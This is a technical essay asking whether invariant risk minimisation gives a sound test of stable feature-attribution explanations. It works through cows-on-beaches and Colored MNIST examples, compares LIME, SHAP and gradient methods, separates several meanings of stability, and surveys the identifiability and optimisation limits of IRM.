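# Does Invariant Risk Minimisation Give a Sound Test for Stable Feature Explanations?

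## What IRM asks of a model and what stability asks of an explanation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for training a machine-learning model on data from several sources so that it relies only on patterns that hold in all of them. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* to address the problem of models that do well on their training data but badly elsewhere. Feature attribution was developed for a different problem, explaining a single output of a model that is too complicated to read. An attribution gives each input feature a number that measures how much the feature contributed to that output. For example, a bank might find that a refused applicant's short credit history lowered the model's score by 0.3 and the size of the loan lowered it by 0.1.

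Attributions are often unstable. The bank may run the same explanation software twice on the same applicant and get different lists of reasons. IRM separates stable patterns from unstable ones, so some researchers have applied the idea to explanations, hoping it would do the same there. But "stable" has one meaning in IRM and several others in the literature on explanations, and whether IRM can serve as a test depends on how those meanings are related.

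### The cow on the beach

Suppose someone trains an image classifier to tell cows from camels, using photographs that mostly show cows on green pasture and camels in desert. The classifier scores well but fails on a cow standing on a beach, because it has learned to tell green pictures from beige ones. Lopez-Paz (2026), who co-authored the original IRM paper, returns to this case in *Against All Likelihood* and adds that the training set may well contain a few cows on beaches, and the model can still reach zero training error by memorising these exceptions. A perfect training score therefore doesn't show that the model has learned to recognise the animals.

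In IRM, an environment is a setting in which data are collected, such as one country or one hospital, with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cows in one environment stand on grass and 90% in another. The animal's shape is a core feature, which means that its predictive relation to the label is the same in every environment considered. A spurious feature, such as the background, predicts the label in some environments through a relation that changes in others.

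Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the data and minimises the average error. Pooling discards the record of which photograph came from where, which was the only evidence that grass is unreliable. Which features count as "core" also depends on the available environments. If every photographer had found cows on grass at the same rate, grass would count as core.

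### The objective

IRM splits a model into two parts. A representation $\Phi$ turns the raw input into some summary of it, and a classifier $w$ turns the summary into a prediction. An invariant predictor is a representation with one classifier on top that is optimal in every environment at once. IRM seeks the invariant predictor with the lowest total training error:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that}\quad R^e(w\circ\Phi)\le R^e(u\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every classifier } u \text{ and every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}.$$

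Here $e$ is an environment, $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ is the set of training environments, and $R^e(w\circ\Phi)$ is the risk in $e$, meaning the average loss of the whole model on data from that environment. IRM takes the sum from ERM and adds the constraint that, in each environment taken separately, keeping $\Phi$ and replacing $w$ with another classifier $u$ cannot lower the risk.

For the usual loss functions, squared error and cross-entropy, the constraint requires that the expected label among inputs with the same representation be the same in every environment. A representation that keeps information about the grass fails, since the probability that a green background comes with a cow differs between the two countries. The objective must also minimise error, because a representation that discards all information about the input would satisfy the constraint as long as cows were equally common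 everywhere.

The constraint puts one minimisation inside another, which is hard to carry out for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace it with a penalty, and call the result IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}} \Big[\, R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 \,\Big].$$

In IRMv1, $\Phi$ produces the prediction itself, and $w$ is a single number, fixed at 1.0, that multiplies it. The gradient $\nabla$ measures how fast the error in environment $e$ would change as the multiplier moved away from 1.0. For the usual convex losses, a gradient of zero means that 1.0 is already the best multiplier for that environment. $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and invariance, and at $\lambda=0$ IRMv1 is just ERM. A low penalty on the training environments carries over to unseen ones only under further conditions, and Lopez-Paz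 concedes that the evidence for IRM's superiority over ERM "was limited".

### A case small enough to do by hand

Example 1 of the 2019 paper has two inputs and a numerical label. Write $s$ for a variance, which each environment sets for itself:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \text{Gaussian}(0,s),\qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \text{Gaussian}(0,s),\qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \text{Gaussian}(0,1).$$

$X_1$ is a cause of $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect of it. Both are noisy measurements of $Y$, since $X_1$ differs from $Y$ by noise of variance $s$ and $X_2$ by noise of variance 1. Least squares weights each input in inverse proportion to its noise variance, which gives $1/(s+1)$ to $X_1$ and $s/(s+1)$ to $X_2$. At $s=1$ the weights are (0.5, 0.5). At $s=4$ they are (0.2, 0.8), because $X_1$ is now the noisier input. Regression on $X_1$ alone gives weight 1 in both environments.

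ERM on equal amounts of data from the two environments lands in between, at about (0.29, 0.71). The mean squared errors of the four rules are easy to work out:

| Rule | Weights on $X_1$, $X_2$ | Error at $s=1$ | Error at $s=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs, fitted at $s=1$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Both inputs, fitted at $s=4$ | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Both inputs, pooled (ERM) | 0.29, 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
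| $X_1$ alone | 1, 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The invariant rule is the worst of the four at $s=1$ and, by a wide margin, at $s=4$. It is useful in environments where $X_2$ is altered directly, which Arjovsky and colleagues allow. If $X_2$ is set to a million regardless of $Y$, for instance, the pooled rule is off by about 700,000, while the invariant rule, which uses $X_1$, still has error $s$.

The IRMv1 penalty can distinguish the two rules without any such extreme environment. If we multiply the pooled rule's prediction by $w$ and differentiate the error at $w=1$, the gradient is +0.61 at $s=1$ and −0.61 at $s=4$. Slightly smaller predictions would therefore lower the error at $s=1$, while slightly larger ones would lower it at $s=4$. The two gradients cancel on pooled data, which is why ERM selects this rule. Their squares add up to 0.75, so the pooled rule's total under IRMv1 is $1.43+0.75\lambda$.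 The $X_1$ rule has zero gradient in both environments, so its total is 5, which is lower than the pooled rule's once $\lambda$ passes about 4.8. The only other linear rule with zero penalty in both environments always predicts zero, and its total error is 10.

A more obvious penalty would have been the distance between $w$ and each environment's best classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues rejected it because of this example. As the representation shrinks $X_2$ towards zero, least squares increases the weight on $X_2$ to compensate, so the distance jumps at the representation IRM is meant to find.

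### Three ways to compute an attribution

The oldest of the three families uses gradients. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) differentiate a class score with respect to every pixel of the image they want to explain. Near that image, the score is roughly linear, and the derivatives are its weights. A small change to a pixel with a large derivative therefore changes the score a lot. The derivatives of a linear model are exactly its weights, so the pooled rule in Example 1 has gradient attributions (0.29, 0.71) at every input.

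LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no access to the model's insides. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate random variations of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and record the model's output on each. They then fit a simple model to those outputs, counting the variations closest to the original most heavily:

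$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g).$$

Here $f$ is the model being explained and $g$ is a candidate from a class $G$ of simple models, usually linear ones with few non-zero weights. The proximity measure $\pi_x$ weights each variation of the input, $\mathcal{L}$ is the weighted squared gap between $f$ and $g$, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The weights of the selected $g$ are the attributions. The neighbourhood is the set of perturbed or similar inputs on which a local explainer fits its simple model, and LIME samples it at random.

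SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, compares the input with a background distribution. Pick a set $S$ of features, keep their values from $x$, fill in the others from background data, and average the model's output. Call the result $v(S)$. The attribution of feature $i$ is the change in $v$ when $i$ joins the set, averaged over all the sets it could join:

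$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $F$ is the set of all features. The attributions add up to the gap between the model's output on $x$ and its average output. For a linear model with independent features the formula collapses to $w_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[x_j])$, weight times distance from the background mean. Take the input (2, 3) in Example 1, where both means are zero. The rule fitted at $s=1$ predicts 2.5, which SHAP splits into 1.0 for $X_1$ and 1.5 for $X_2$. The rule fitted at $s=4$ predicts 2.8, split into 0.4 and 2.4. The $X_1$ rule predicts 2, and all of it goes to $X_1$.

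SHAP attributions depend on how missing feature values are filled in. Lundberg and Lee define the missing values by conditioning on the known ones, and treat independence as an approximation. But $X_1$ and $X_2$ are correlated, so true conditioning gives $X_2$ an attribution of 0.5 at $s=1$ and 0.67 at $s=4$ under the $X_1$ rule. The rule ignores $X_2$, but knowing $X_2$ helps one guess $X_1$. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) recalls an earlier framing of this choice as "true to the model or true to the data", with neither option correct for every purpose. The version that breaks the correlation is better for asking what a model relies on, and the 2.5 and 2.8 above use it.

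LIME, gradients and SHAP can all explain a case without its true label $Y$. LIME fits its linear model to the outputs of $f$, and gradients and SHAP are also computed from $f$ alone. The resulting attribution describes how $f$ behaves at or around a single point, whereas IRM's condition relates a representation to $Y$ across whole distributions of data.

### Fidelity, and four things called stability

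Fidelity is how closely an explanation reproduces the behaviour of the model it explains. Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Invariant Explanations*, whose LINEX method applies the IRM idea to a LIME-like explainer, measure its opposite, infidelity, as the average absolute gap between the model's output on each test input and the output of the explanation fitted there:

$$\text{INFD}=\frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x\in D_t}\big|y_b(x)-y_e^{x}(x)\big|.$$

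$D_t$ is the test set, $y_b$ is the model and $y_e^x$ is the explanation at $x$. An explanation can do well on this measure by accident. At the input (2, 2), an explanation that credits everything to $X_2$ gives the same output as the $X_1$ rule but is wrong about what the rule does. Checking the match across the neighbourhood, as LIME's loss does, reveals the error, because the two outputs differ whenever $X_1$ and $X_2$ do. Dhurandhar and colleagues also report a generalised infidelity, which applies each explanation to nearby test inputs.

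Stability is messier, because the one word covers several properties:

| Kind | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling stability | The attribution for one input stays the same when a randomised explainer is run again. | Two LIME runs on one loan refusal give income the same score. |
| Neighbour stability | Similar inputs to the same model receive similar attributions. | Two applicants whose incomes differ by ten euros get nearly the same explanation. |
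| Retraining stability | The attribution for one input stays the same when the model is trained again, on other data or from another random start. | A hospital refits its model, and one patient's explanation does not move. |
| Environment stability | A feature's attribution under one fixed model stays the same when computed on data from different environments. | One model's attribution to blood pressure is equal on data from Oslo and from Lima. |

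Authors rarely distinguish these kinds of stability. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) defines stability as agreement between repeated LIME calls, which is resampling stability. Dhurandhar and colleagues refer to variation in attributions "for the same or close by examples", which also includes neighbour stability. A method can do well on one kind and badly on another, so a result about "stable explanations" is hard to use without knowing what the experimenters varied.

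Resampling is the simplest case because only the random draws change, though the measured stability depends on which of them are redrawn. *S-LIME* (2021) reports 100 LIME runs on one case from a breast-cancer dataset, each selecting the five most important features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran each explainer 50 times per input and measured how far down the ranking neighbouring features stay clearly separated. SHAP generally did better than LIME, and on two of four datasets its scores were identical across runs to within rounding. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found SHAP much less stable. On a dataset of 45,000 credit records, two SHAP runs on the same applicant and the same neural network disagreed about the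 most important feature in 42.9% of comparisons. The most likely reason for the difference is that Hwang and colleagues drew a new background of 100 records for each run, whereas Conti and colleagues seem to have kept theirs fixed.

For neighbour stability, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, supply the standard measure. Around an input $x$, search a small ball for the neighbour $x'$ that makes the ratio

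$$\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

as large as possible, where $\phi$ is the vector of attributions. A large value means that a tiny step in the input can rewrite the explanation. In one of their tests, an image network called two almost indistinguishable pictures a bull mastiff, with probabilities 0.7308 and 0.7307, and the gradient maps for the two were strikingly different. LIME and SHAP gave steady explanations for a linear classifier and erratic ones for a small neural network on the same kind of data, which suggests that the model is part of the trouble. Theory points the same way. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, prove that smoother models give better guarantees of similar explanations for similar inputs, for SHAP among other methods.

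Retraining changes the model itself. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) shows how to isolate the effect by explaining every refitted model on the same 200 held-out patients, with the same background data and settings, so under a deterministic explainer any difference must come from the models. Hwang and colleagues varied the training seed and the explainer's seed in turn. Retraining generally caused more disagreement than rerunning SHAP on their small datasets (392 and 988 records), while rerunning SHAP caused more on the large ones.

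Environment stability keeps the model fixed and changes the data. *From Training to Deployment* (2026) builds a test on it that measures how much a model's dependence on each feature varies across environments.

Of the kinds of stability asked of an explanation, retraining stability is the closest to what IRM requires. In Example 1, refitting on both inputs changes the gradient attributions from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.8), while refitting the $X_1$ rule leaves it unchanged. More generally, if we freeze an invariant predictor's representation and refit the classifier on data from any one training environment, then by definition we get the same model with the same attributions, provided the best classifier is unique. This result does not cover a full retraining in which $\Phi$ changes too, and it does not limit how much attributions can differ between two neighbouring inputs or two runs of LIME.

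### What a sound criterion would need

A test is sound, in the logician's sense, if it passes only what should pass. It may still reject some good explanations, which is a drawback but does not make it unsound. For IRM, or anything built on it, to be a sound test of stable explanations, any explanation that passes must be stable in some named sense and remain faithful to the model.

The test would be worthless without the demand for fidelity, because an explainer that returns the same numbers for every input and every model is perfectly stable in all four senses. Real methods can move towards this extreme. One common way to steady SHAP is to replace the background data with a handful of cluster averages. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs. But when they compared the results on the credit data with SHAP computed on the full background, 89% of the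 comparisons for a decision tree showed more disagreement over the top three features than the study's reference level, against 6% for ordinary random sampling. They point out that this is not strictly an error, because a compressed background defines a different quantity. Still, a user would be wrong to treat the steadier numbers as better estimates of the original quantity.

Fidelity and neighbour stability can also conflict. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that splits first on one feature. Two inputs that differ only in that feature, with values of 2.99 and 3.01, go down different branches, where the tree may use entirely different features. A correct explainer has to return different explanations for them. A sound criterion should show that no explanation near the split is both stable and faithful. Smoothing the two explanations together would make them pass when neither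 should.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that an explanation used to debug a model should include whatever the model used, artefacts and all, but that one meant also to help people understand the phenomenon behind the data should include only the aspects the model uses consistently. The second aim is reasonable, but the explanation's scores then no longer cover everything the model uses. An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows the drawback. They deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After LIME had highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. An explainer that dropped the snow as an artefact would have left out the evidence those students needed to judge the classifier.

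Snow is a spurious feature, but the explanation that pointed to it was good. The claim that a stable attribution marks a core feature is therefore separate from soundness, and Example 1 is a counterexample to it. The gradient attributions of the pooled rule are (0.29, 0.71) at every input and on every run, whatever environment the data come from. They describe the rule exactly, and they put most of the weight on $X_2$, the spurious feature. Retraining on more of the same mixture would not change them. Only refitting in a different environment shows that $X_2$ is spurious, because its weight moves to 0.5 at $s=1$ or 0.8 at $s=4$.

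## When invariance across environments picks out the core features

In Example 1, refitting in a second environment showed that $X_2$ was spurious. IRM automates that comparison, but it identifies the core features only under certain assumptions. The same mechanism must produce the label in every environment. There must be enough environments, they must differ in the right directions, and the spurious relations must vary between them. The optimiser must also find the solution that the theory describes. Much of the later research on IRM is about what happens when one of these assumptions fails.

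### A label mechanism that every environment shares

Arjovsky and colleagues describe the data by structural equations, one per variable, each of which computes that variable from its direct causes and some noise. Changing one or more of the equations produces a new environment. They allow any change that keeps the causal graph free of cycles, holds the noise variance of $Y$ within a finite range, and satisfies

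$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e\mid \mathrm{Pa}(Y)]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \mathrm{Pa}(Y)],$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}(Y)$ stands for the direct causes of $Y$. The inputs may change in any way and the label may get noisier, but the average label for given causes has to stay put. A hospital that starts diagnosing a disease at a lower threshold breaks this condition.

IRM can select a rule that is invariant by its own definition but corresponds to nothing in the process that generated the data, as a variant of Example 1 shows. The variant keeps $s=1$ in both environments, but the second generates the label as $Y\leftarrow 2X_1+\text{noise}$. No weight on $X_1$ alone is now optimal in both, since the best weight is 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second. The two zero-gradient equations still have two solutions: the rule that always predicts zero, and a rule with weights of about (0.37, −0.14) on $X_1$ and $X_2$.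 IRM selects the second rule because its total error is 6.86, against 7 for predicting zero. This is barely an improvement, and the simple compromise $1.5X_1$ has a total error of only 2.5. The selected rule also puts a negative weight on $X_2$, even though $X_2$ rises with $Y$ in both environments.

### Enough environments, differing in the right directions

Two random halves of one dataset are useless as environments because they follow the same distribution. Splitting the data on an arbitrary variable creates differences, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that it can also destroy the invariance one is looking for. Lopez-Paz quotes the philosopher Federica Russo's remark that there is no "golden recipe" for choosing environments, and calls this a central obstacle for the field.

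The original guarantee covers linear models. Suppose $Y^e=Z_1^e\cdot\gamma+\epsilon^e$, where $Z_1$ holds the core features and the noise $\epsilon$ is independent of them. The model sees only $X$, a linear scramble of $Z_1$ with spurious features $Z_2$, from which some linear map can recover $Z_1$. Let $d$ be the dimension of $X$ and $r$ the rank of $\Phi$, meaning the number of independent directions it keeps. Arjovsky and colleagues ask two things of the training environments, one about their number and one about their diversity, and call the combined condition linear general position of degree $r$:

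$$|\mathcal{E}_{tr}|>d-r+\frac{d}{r}\quad\text{and}\quad \dim\Big(\mathrm{span}\big\{\mathbb{E}[X^eX^{e\top}]\,x-\mathbb{E}[X^e\epsilon^e]\big\}_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}}\Big)>d-r\ \text{ for every non-zero } x\in\mathbb{R}^d.$$

Under this condition, a predictor built on a rank-$r$ representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all of them.

The proof uses the second half of the condition to show that an invariant predictor must match the true relation. Let $v$ be the predictor's weights on $X$, let $v^*$ be the weights that express the true relation, and set $x=v-v^*$. The vector inside the braces then measures how the predictor's errors in environment $e$ correlate with the inputs. Invariance means that refitting the classifier can't use those correlations to reduce its error, so $\Phi$ must send each of these vectors to zero. But a representation of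 rank $r$ sends only a $(d-r)$-dimensional space to zero, and if $v$ differed from $v^*$, the condition would require the vectors to span more than $d-r$ dimensions. So $v=v^*$.

The count is demanding. With ten inputs and a representation of rank five, it comes to eight environments. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) restates the theorem for rank one, where ten inputs need twenty. Arjovsky and colleagues call their own theorem pessimistic and report that two environments were often enough in experiments. (Two are enough in Example 1, where the formula asks for four.)

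The theorem also leaves a gap, because it concerns any representation that satisfies the constraint and has a given rank, and nothing in it ties that rank to the solution IRM selects. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, closed the gap for a simple classification model. A label $y=\pm1$ comes first, and then core features $z_c$ and spurious features $z_e$:

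$$z_c\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

Only $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ depend on the environment. There are $E$ environments and $d_e$ spurious features. If the input is a linear function of the features and $E>d_e$, every non-trivial linear solution that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores the spurious features, except in degenerate cases. If $E\le d_e$ and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some predictor that uses spurious features satisfies the constraint and has lower risk than the best predictor that uses only the core features. Since IRM minimises risk subject to this constraint, its optimum then uses spurious features.

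For example, suppose the two spurious features are snow and fencing in photographs of wolves and huskies. At one site the amount of snow averages +2 for wolves and −2 for huskies, with unit variance, and fencing is unrelated to the animal. At the other site fencing has those averages and snow is unrelated. Neither feature is stable, but their sum predicts the animal equally well at both sites and with the same best coefficient. A representation that keeps the shape of the animal plus this sum satisfies IRM's constraint, and it beats shape alone because it carries more information. The sum would fail the constraint if there were a third site where snow and fencing both averaged ±2, because its best coefficient would be different there. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that with $E\le d_e$ a solution that uses only spurious features can have lower error than the core predictor, in any training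 environment where the spurious signal is strong enough. They think $E>d_e$ is unlikely in practice, which seems right for photographs because they contain so many background details.

In June 2026 Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, reached the same number by another route. For a $k$-dimensional subspace $V$ of the inputs, with $X_V$ the part of the input that lies in it, they define the invariance gap

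$$\mathcal{I}_{gap}(V)=\max_{e\ne e'}\ \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(\mathbb{P}_e(Y\mid X_V)\,\|\,\mathbb{P}_{e'}(Y\mid X_V)\big)\big],$$

where $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two distributions are. The core subspace has zero gap, and the environments identify it if no other $k$-dimensional subspace does. That much is close to a definition. The substance is a condition for a model in which the spurious features equal $\mu^{(e)}Y$ plus noise. There, identification follows, barring exact coincidences, if the matrix

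$$\mathcal{F}=\sum_{e<e'}(\mu^{(e)}-\mu^{(e')})(\mu^{(e)}-\mu^{(e')})^\top$$

has full rank $d-k$. A set of $E$ environments gives $\mathcal{F}$ a rank of at most $E-1$, so full rank takes at least $d-k+1$ environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions. Zhou and colleagues add that fewer can do when the spurious variation is confined to a few directions.

These results are for linear models. Arjovsky and colleagues report that they tried and failed to state a nonlinear version of general position. Rosenfeld and colleagues then showed why such a guarantee is hard to get. They construct a representation using balls around each training environment's averages in the space of spurious features. It returns only the core features for inputs inside the balls and all the features for inputs outside them, where the classifier uses everything as ERM would. With 1,000 spurious features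 and a moderate radius ($\epsilon=1.5$ in their notation), at most about three training inputs in $10^{14}$ fall outside the balls, so the IRM penalty is practically zero. In a new environment whose averages lie far from the training ones, almost every input falls outside, and the model behaves like ERM. If the spurious relations are also reversed strongly enough, the model is wrong on roughly 97.5% of inputs or more.

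This existence proof shows that a low training error and a low penalty together can't rule out such a patchwork, though it leaves open whether training a neural network ever produces one.

### Spurious relations that vary enough to register

Zhou and colleagues prove for their model that no amount of data can separate the spurious features from the core features if the spurious features relate to the label in the same way in every environment. The extreme case is a single environment, where the invariance objective reduces to ERM, as Li and Xie (2025) point out in *Feature Matching Intervention*.

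Between no variation and plenty, the price is data. Zhou and colleagues write $\gamma$ for how far the average spurious feature, at given core features, moves between environments. Provided that the variation reaches every spurious direction, the number of samples needed per environment scales as

$$n^*\propto\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2},$$

so halving $\gamma$ quadruples the data needed. In their synthetic tests, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 took the share of core features correctly selected from 20% to 100%. In a separate comparison, ten times as much data took it from 70% to 100%. A few very different hospitals can therefore be worth more than many similar ones.

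Low variation also has a specific effect on IRMv1. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that if a model's total training risk is at most $\delta$, then in every training environment

$$|\nabla_w R^e(w\cdot\Phi)|^2\le 2L_\Phi\,\delta,$$

where $L_\Phi$ limits how fast the gradient can change. The reason is elementary: risk is never negative, and a curve that can bend only so fast can't be steep where it is nearly zero, or it would cross below. So a low training error already guarantees a low penalty, whatever features produced it.

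Suppose labels are ±1, colour agrees with the label in 99% of photographs in one environment and 98% in the other, and shape agrees in 75% of both. The rule that predicts 0.97 times the colour has a total squared error of 0.12, and its gradients are only ±0.019. The best rule based on shape has a total error of 1.5 and no penalty. The IRMv1 objective is therefore lower for colour than for shape until $\lambda$ passes about 1,800, compared with 4.8 in Example 1. The problem is worse for a network large enough to memorise its training set, because zero training error means zero penalty at every $\lambda$. Yoshida and Slavakis propose weighting the environments' penalties unequally, with negative weights allowed, to imitate environments that differ more than the available ones.

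### An optimisation problem that can be solved

IRMv1 replaces "no classifier does better" with "no single multiplier does better". Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that this substitution can reverse the outcome. They reduce Colored MNIST, a test from the original IRM paper in which the colour of a handwritten digit is the spurious feature, to two bits. $X_1$ stands for the digit and agrees with the label 90% of the time. $X_2$ stands for the colour and agrees 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. Each resulting predictor is a weighted sum of the two bits, and the loss is half the squared error:

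| Method | Weight on digit | Weight on colour | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM as defined | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a single multiplier | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical version of IRM relies on colour more than ERM does, because its test misses errors that cancel out. In the 80% environment, when digit and colour both point to +1, the average label is 0.946 and the model outputs 0.956, which is slightly too high. When the digit points to +1 and the colour to −1, the average label is 0.385 and the model outputs 0.294, which is too low. Weighted by how often each case occurs and by the size of the model's output, the two errors offset each other, so multiplying every output by the same number can't improve the fit. IRM as defined would reject the model because it lets the classifier correct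 each output separately.

More environments don't help IRMv1, because the same cancellation occurs at every level of agreement between colour and label. Any two distinct environments of this kind are enough for IRM as defined to find the invariant predictors. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images with the same proportions, IRMv1 and ERM did about equally well, so the failure was milder than the theory predicts. On the original proportions, where the digit agrees with the label only 75% of the time and the colour agrees more often, IRMv1 did clearly better than ERM.

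Finite samples cause a separate problem. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the single-multiplier version works and shifted the frequencies by at most 0.005, about as much as sampling noise might. After the shift, the only solution left was to always predict zero. A moderate $\lambda$ tolerates such noise, but nobody has a principled way to choose it. Arjovsky and colleagues chose theirs for Colored MNIST using results that included the test environment.

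The optimiser matters as well. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) trained IRMv1 with a plain penalty and with an augmented Lagrangian, which adjusts the strength of the constraint during training. With the plain penalty, IRMv1 had a loss of 0.69 in both training and testing on all three classification tasks, the same as a model that gives each class a probability of one half. On one version of Colored MNIST, the augmented Lagrangian cut the test loss to 0.47, compared with 0.73 for ERM and 0.24 for a model given the right features.

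Some instances may be too difficult for any practical method to solve. Zhou and colleagues construct problems where exhaustive search recovers the core direction from a reasonable amount of data, but any efficient algorithm that did so would also solve a problem they assume to be hard. The result applies to the worst case and depends on that assumption, which they don't derive from better-known conjectures. In their simulations, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy.

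### When the penalty discards core features

So far the failures have let spurious features in. IRM can also throw core features out, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DivIL*, call over-invariance. Let $Z^c$ be the core features. A subset $O^c$ of them is over-invariant if

$$\mathbb{E}_{tr}[Y\mid O^c]=\mathbb{E}_{tr}[Y\mid Z^c]\quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}_{te}[Y\mid O^c]\ne\mathbb{E}_{te}[Y\mid Z^c],$$

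where the subscripts stand for training and test data. The subset is as good as the full set during training and worse afterwards.

Wang and colleagues simulated eight core features with averages of ±10 and standard deviations from 0.1 to 5. They measured how strongly the trained representation responded to some of the features when all other inputs were set to zero. Models trained with IRMv1, or with a related method that penalises differences in risk between environments, learned some core features only weakly. The penalty may not be the whole cause. Each of the eight features identifies the label almost perfectly by itself, so a network could do well in training with only a few of them under any objective.

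Kamath and colleagues give a cleaner case where IRM has to discard a core feature. In every environment they construct, the average label is $0.3x_1$ given $x_1$ and $0.3x_2$ given $x_2$. But the average given both features varies between environments, so an invariant predictor can use either feature but not both. The predictor that uses $x_1$ has loss 0.47 in every environment, while the one that uses $x_2$ has loss $0.47+0.09\,\theta$, where $\theta$ is a parameter of the environment between −1/6 and 1/3. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects $x_2$, which has the higher loss wherever $\theta$ is positive.

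Adding environments, the usual remedy for spurious features, makes this problem worse. Each one adds a constraint, so the set of invariant predictors can only shrink. If a symptom is informative in nine hospitals but the tenth records it differently, a strict invariance requirement removes it for all ten. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, prove that adding environments can only reduce the information about the label in an optimal invariant representation. This result is related but doesn't carry over to IRM directly, because it concerns a different invariance, that of the representation's distribution for a given label. They also found that with a fixed training budget, test accuracy first rose with the number of environments and then declined.

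### An invariant feature need not be a cause

Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is invariant across all permitted environments exactly when it uses only the direct causes of $Y$. But those environments include every possible intervention on the inputs, such as setting $X_2$ to a million. Real datasets contain only a handful of environments, and many features that do not cause $Y$ can look stable across them.

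A non-core feature can also be an invariant predictor. The classic case is a feature that shares a cause with the outcome. Smoking stains the fingers and causes lung cancer. If smoking is equally common among every hospital's patients and has both effects at the same rates, stained fingers predict cancer equally well in all the hospitals. The way data are collected can also make a non-core feature invariant. If every hospital in the set uses a portable scanner for patients too ill to walk, the look of a portable scan is an invariant predictor of severe illness.

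Effects of the label can also pass the invariance test. If $s=1$ in every environment of Example 1, the rule with weights (0.5, 0.5) is invariant, although $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' model as written, even the core features are effects of the label, though the paper remarks that the causation could equally be read the other way. Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, call predictors response-dependent if the outcome affects them, as with downstream readouts in biology and variables recorded after the outcome in economics. They say a set of predictors $I$ has predictive invariance if $p^{(e)}(y\mid x_I)$ is the same in every environment, and structural invariance if the predictors are also independent of the noise in the equation for $y$. $X_2$ fails this second requirement because it contains the noise in $Y$.

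The stricter definition is hard to check. For a feature $x_j$ outside the true set, let $\alpha_j^{(e)}$ be its dependence on the outcome and $\sigma_j^{(e)}$ its own noise. The identifiability theorem of Zhang and colleagues rules out a set that adds such features to the true one only if the sum of $(\alpha_j^{(e)}/\sigma_j^{(e)})^2$ over the added features differs between at least two environments. A post-outcome variable that every site records in the same way shows no such difference, so the theorem guarantees nothing about it. Separating causes from stable effects also requires variation between environments, or knowledge from outside the data, such as the order of events.

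### The record against ordinary training

IRM's early successes were on data designed to suit it, such as Colored MNIST, where the relation between colour and label reverses at test time and a model that follows colour is wrong 90% of the time. IRM did less well on broader tests. In 2021 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ERM with modern networks and data augmentation matched the state of the art in generalising to new environments. Yoshida and Slavakis wrote in 2025 that IRMv1 and its variants still often failed to beat a well-tuned ERM.

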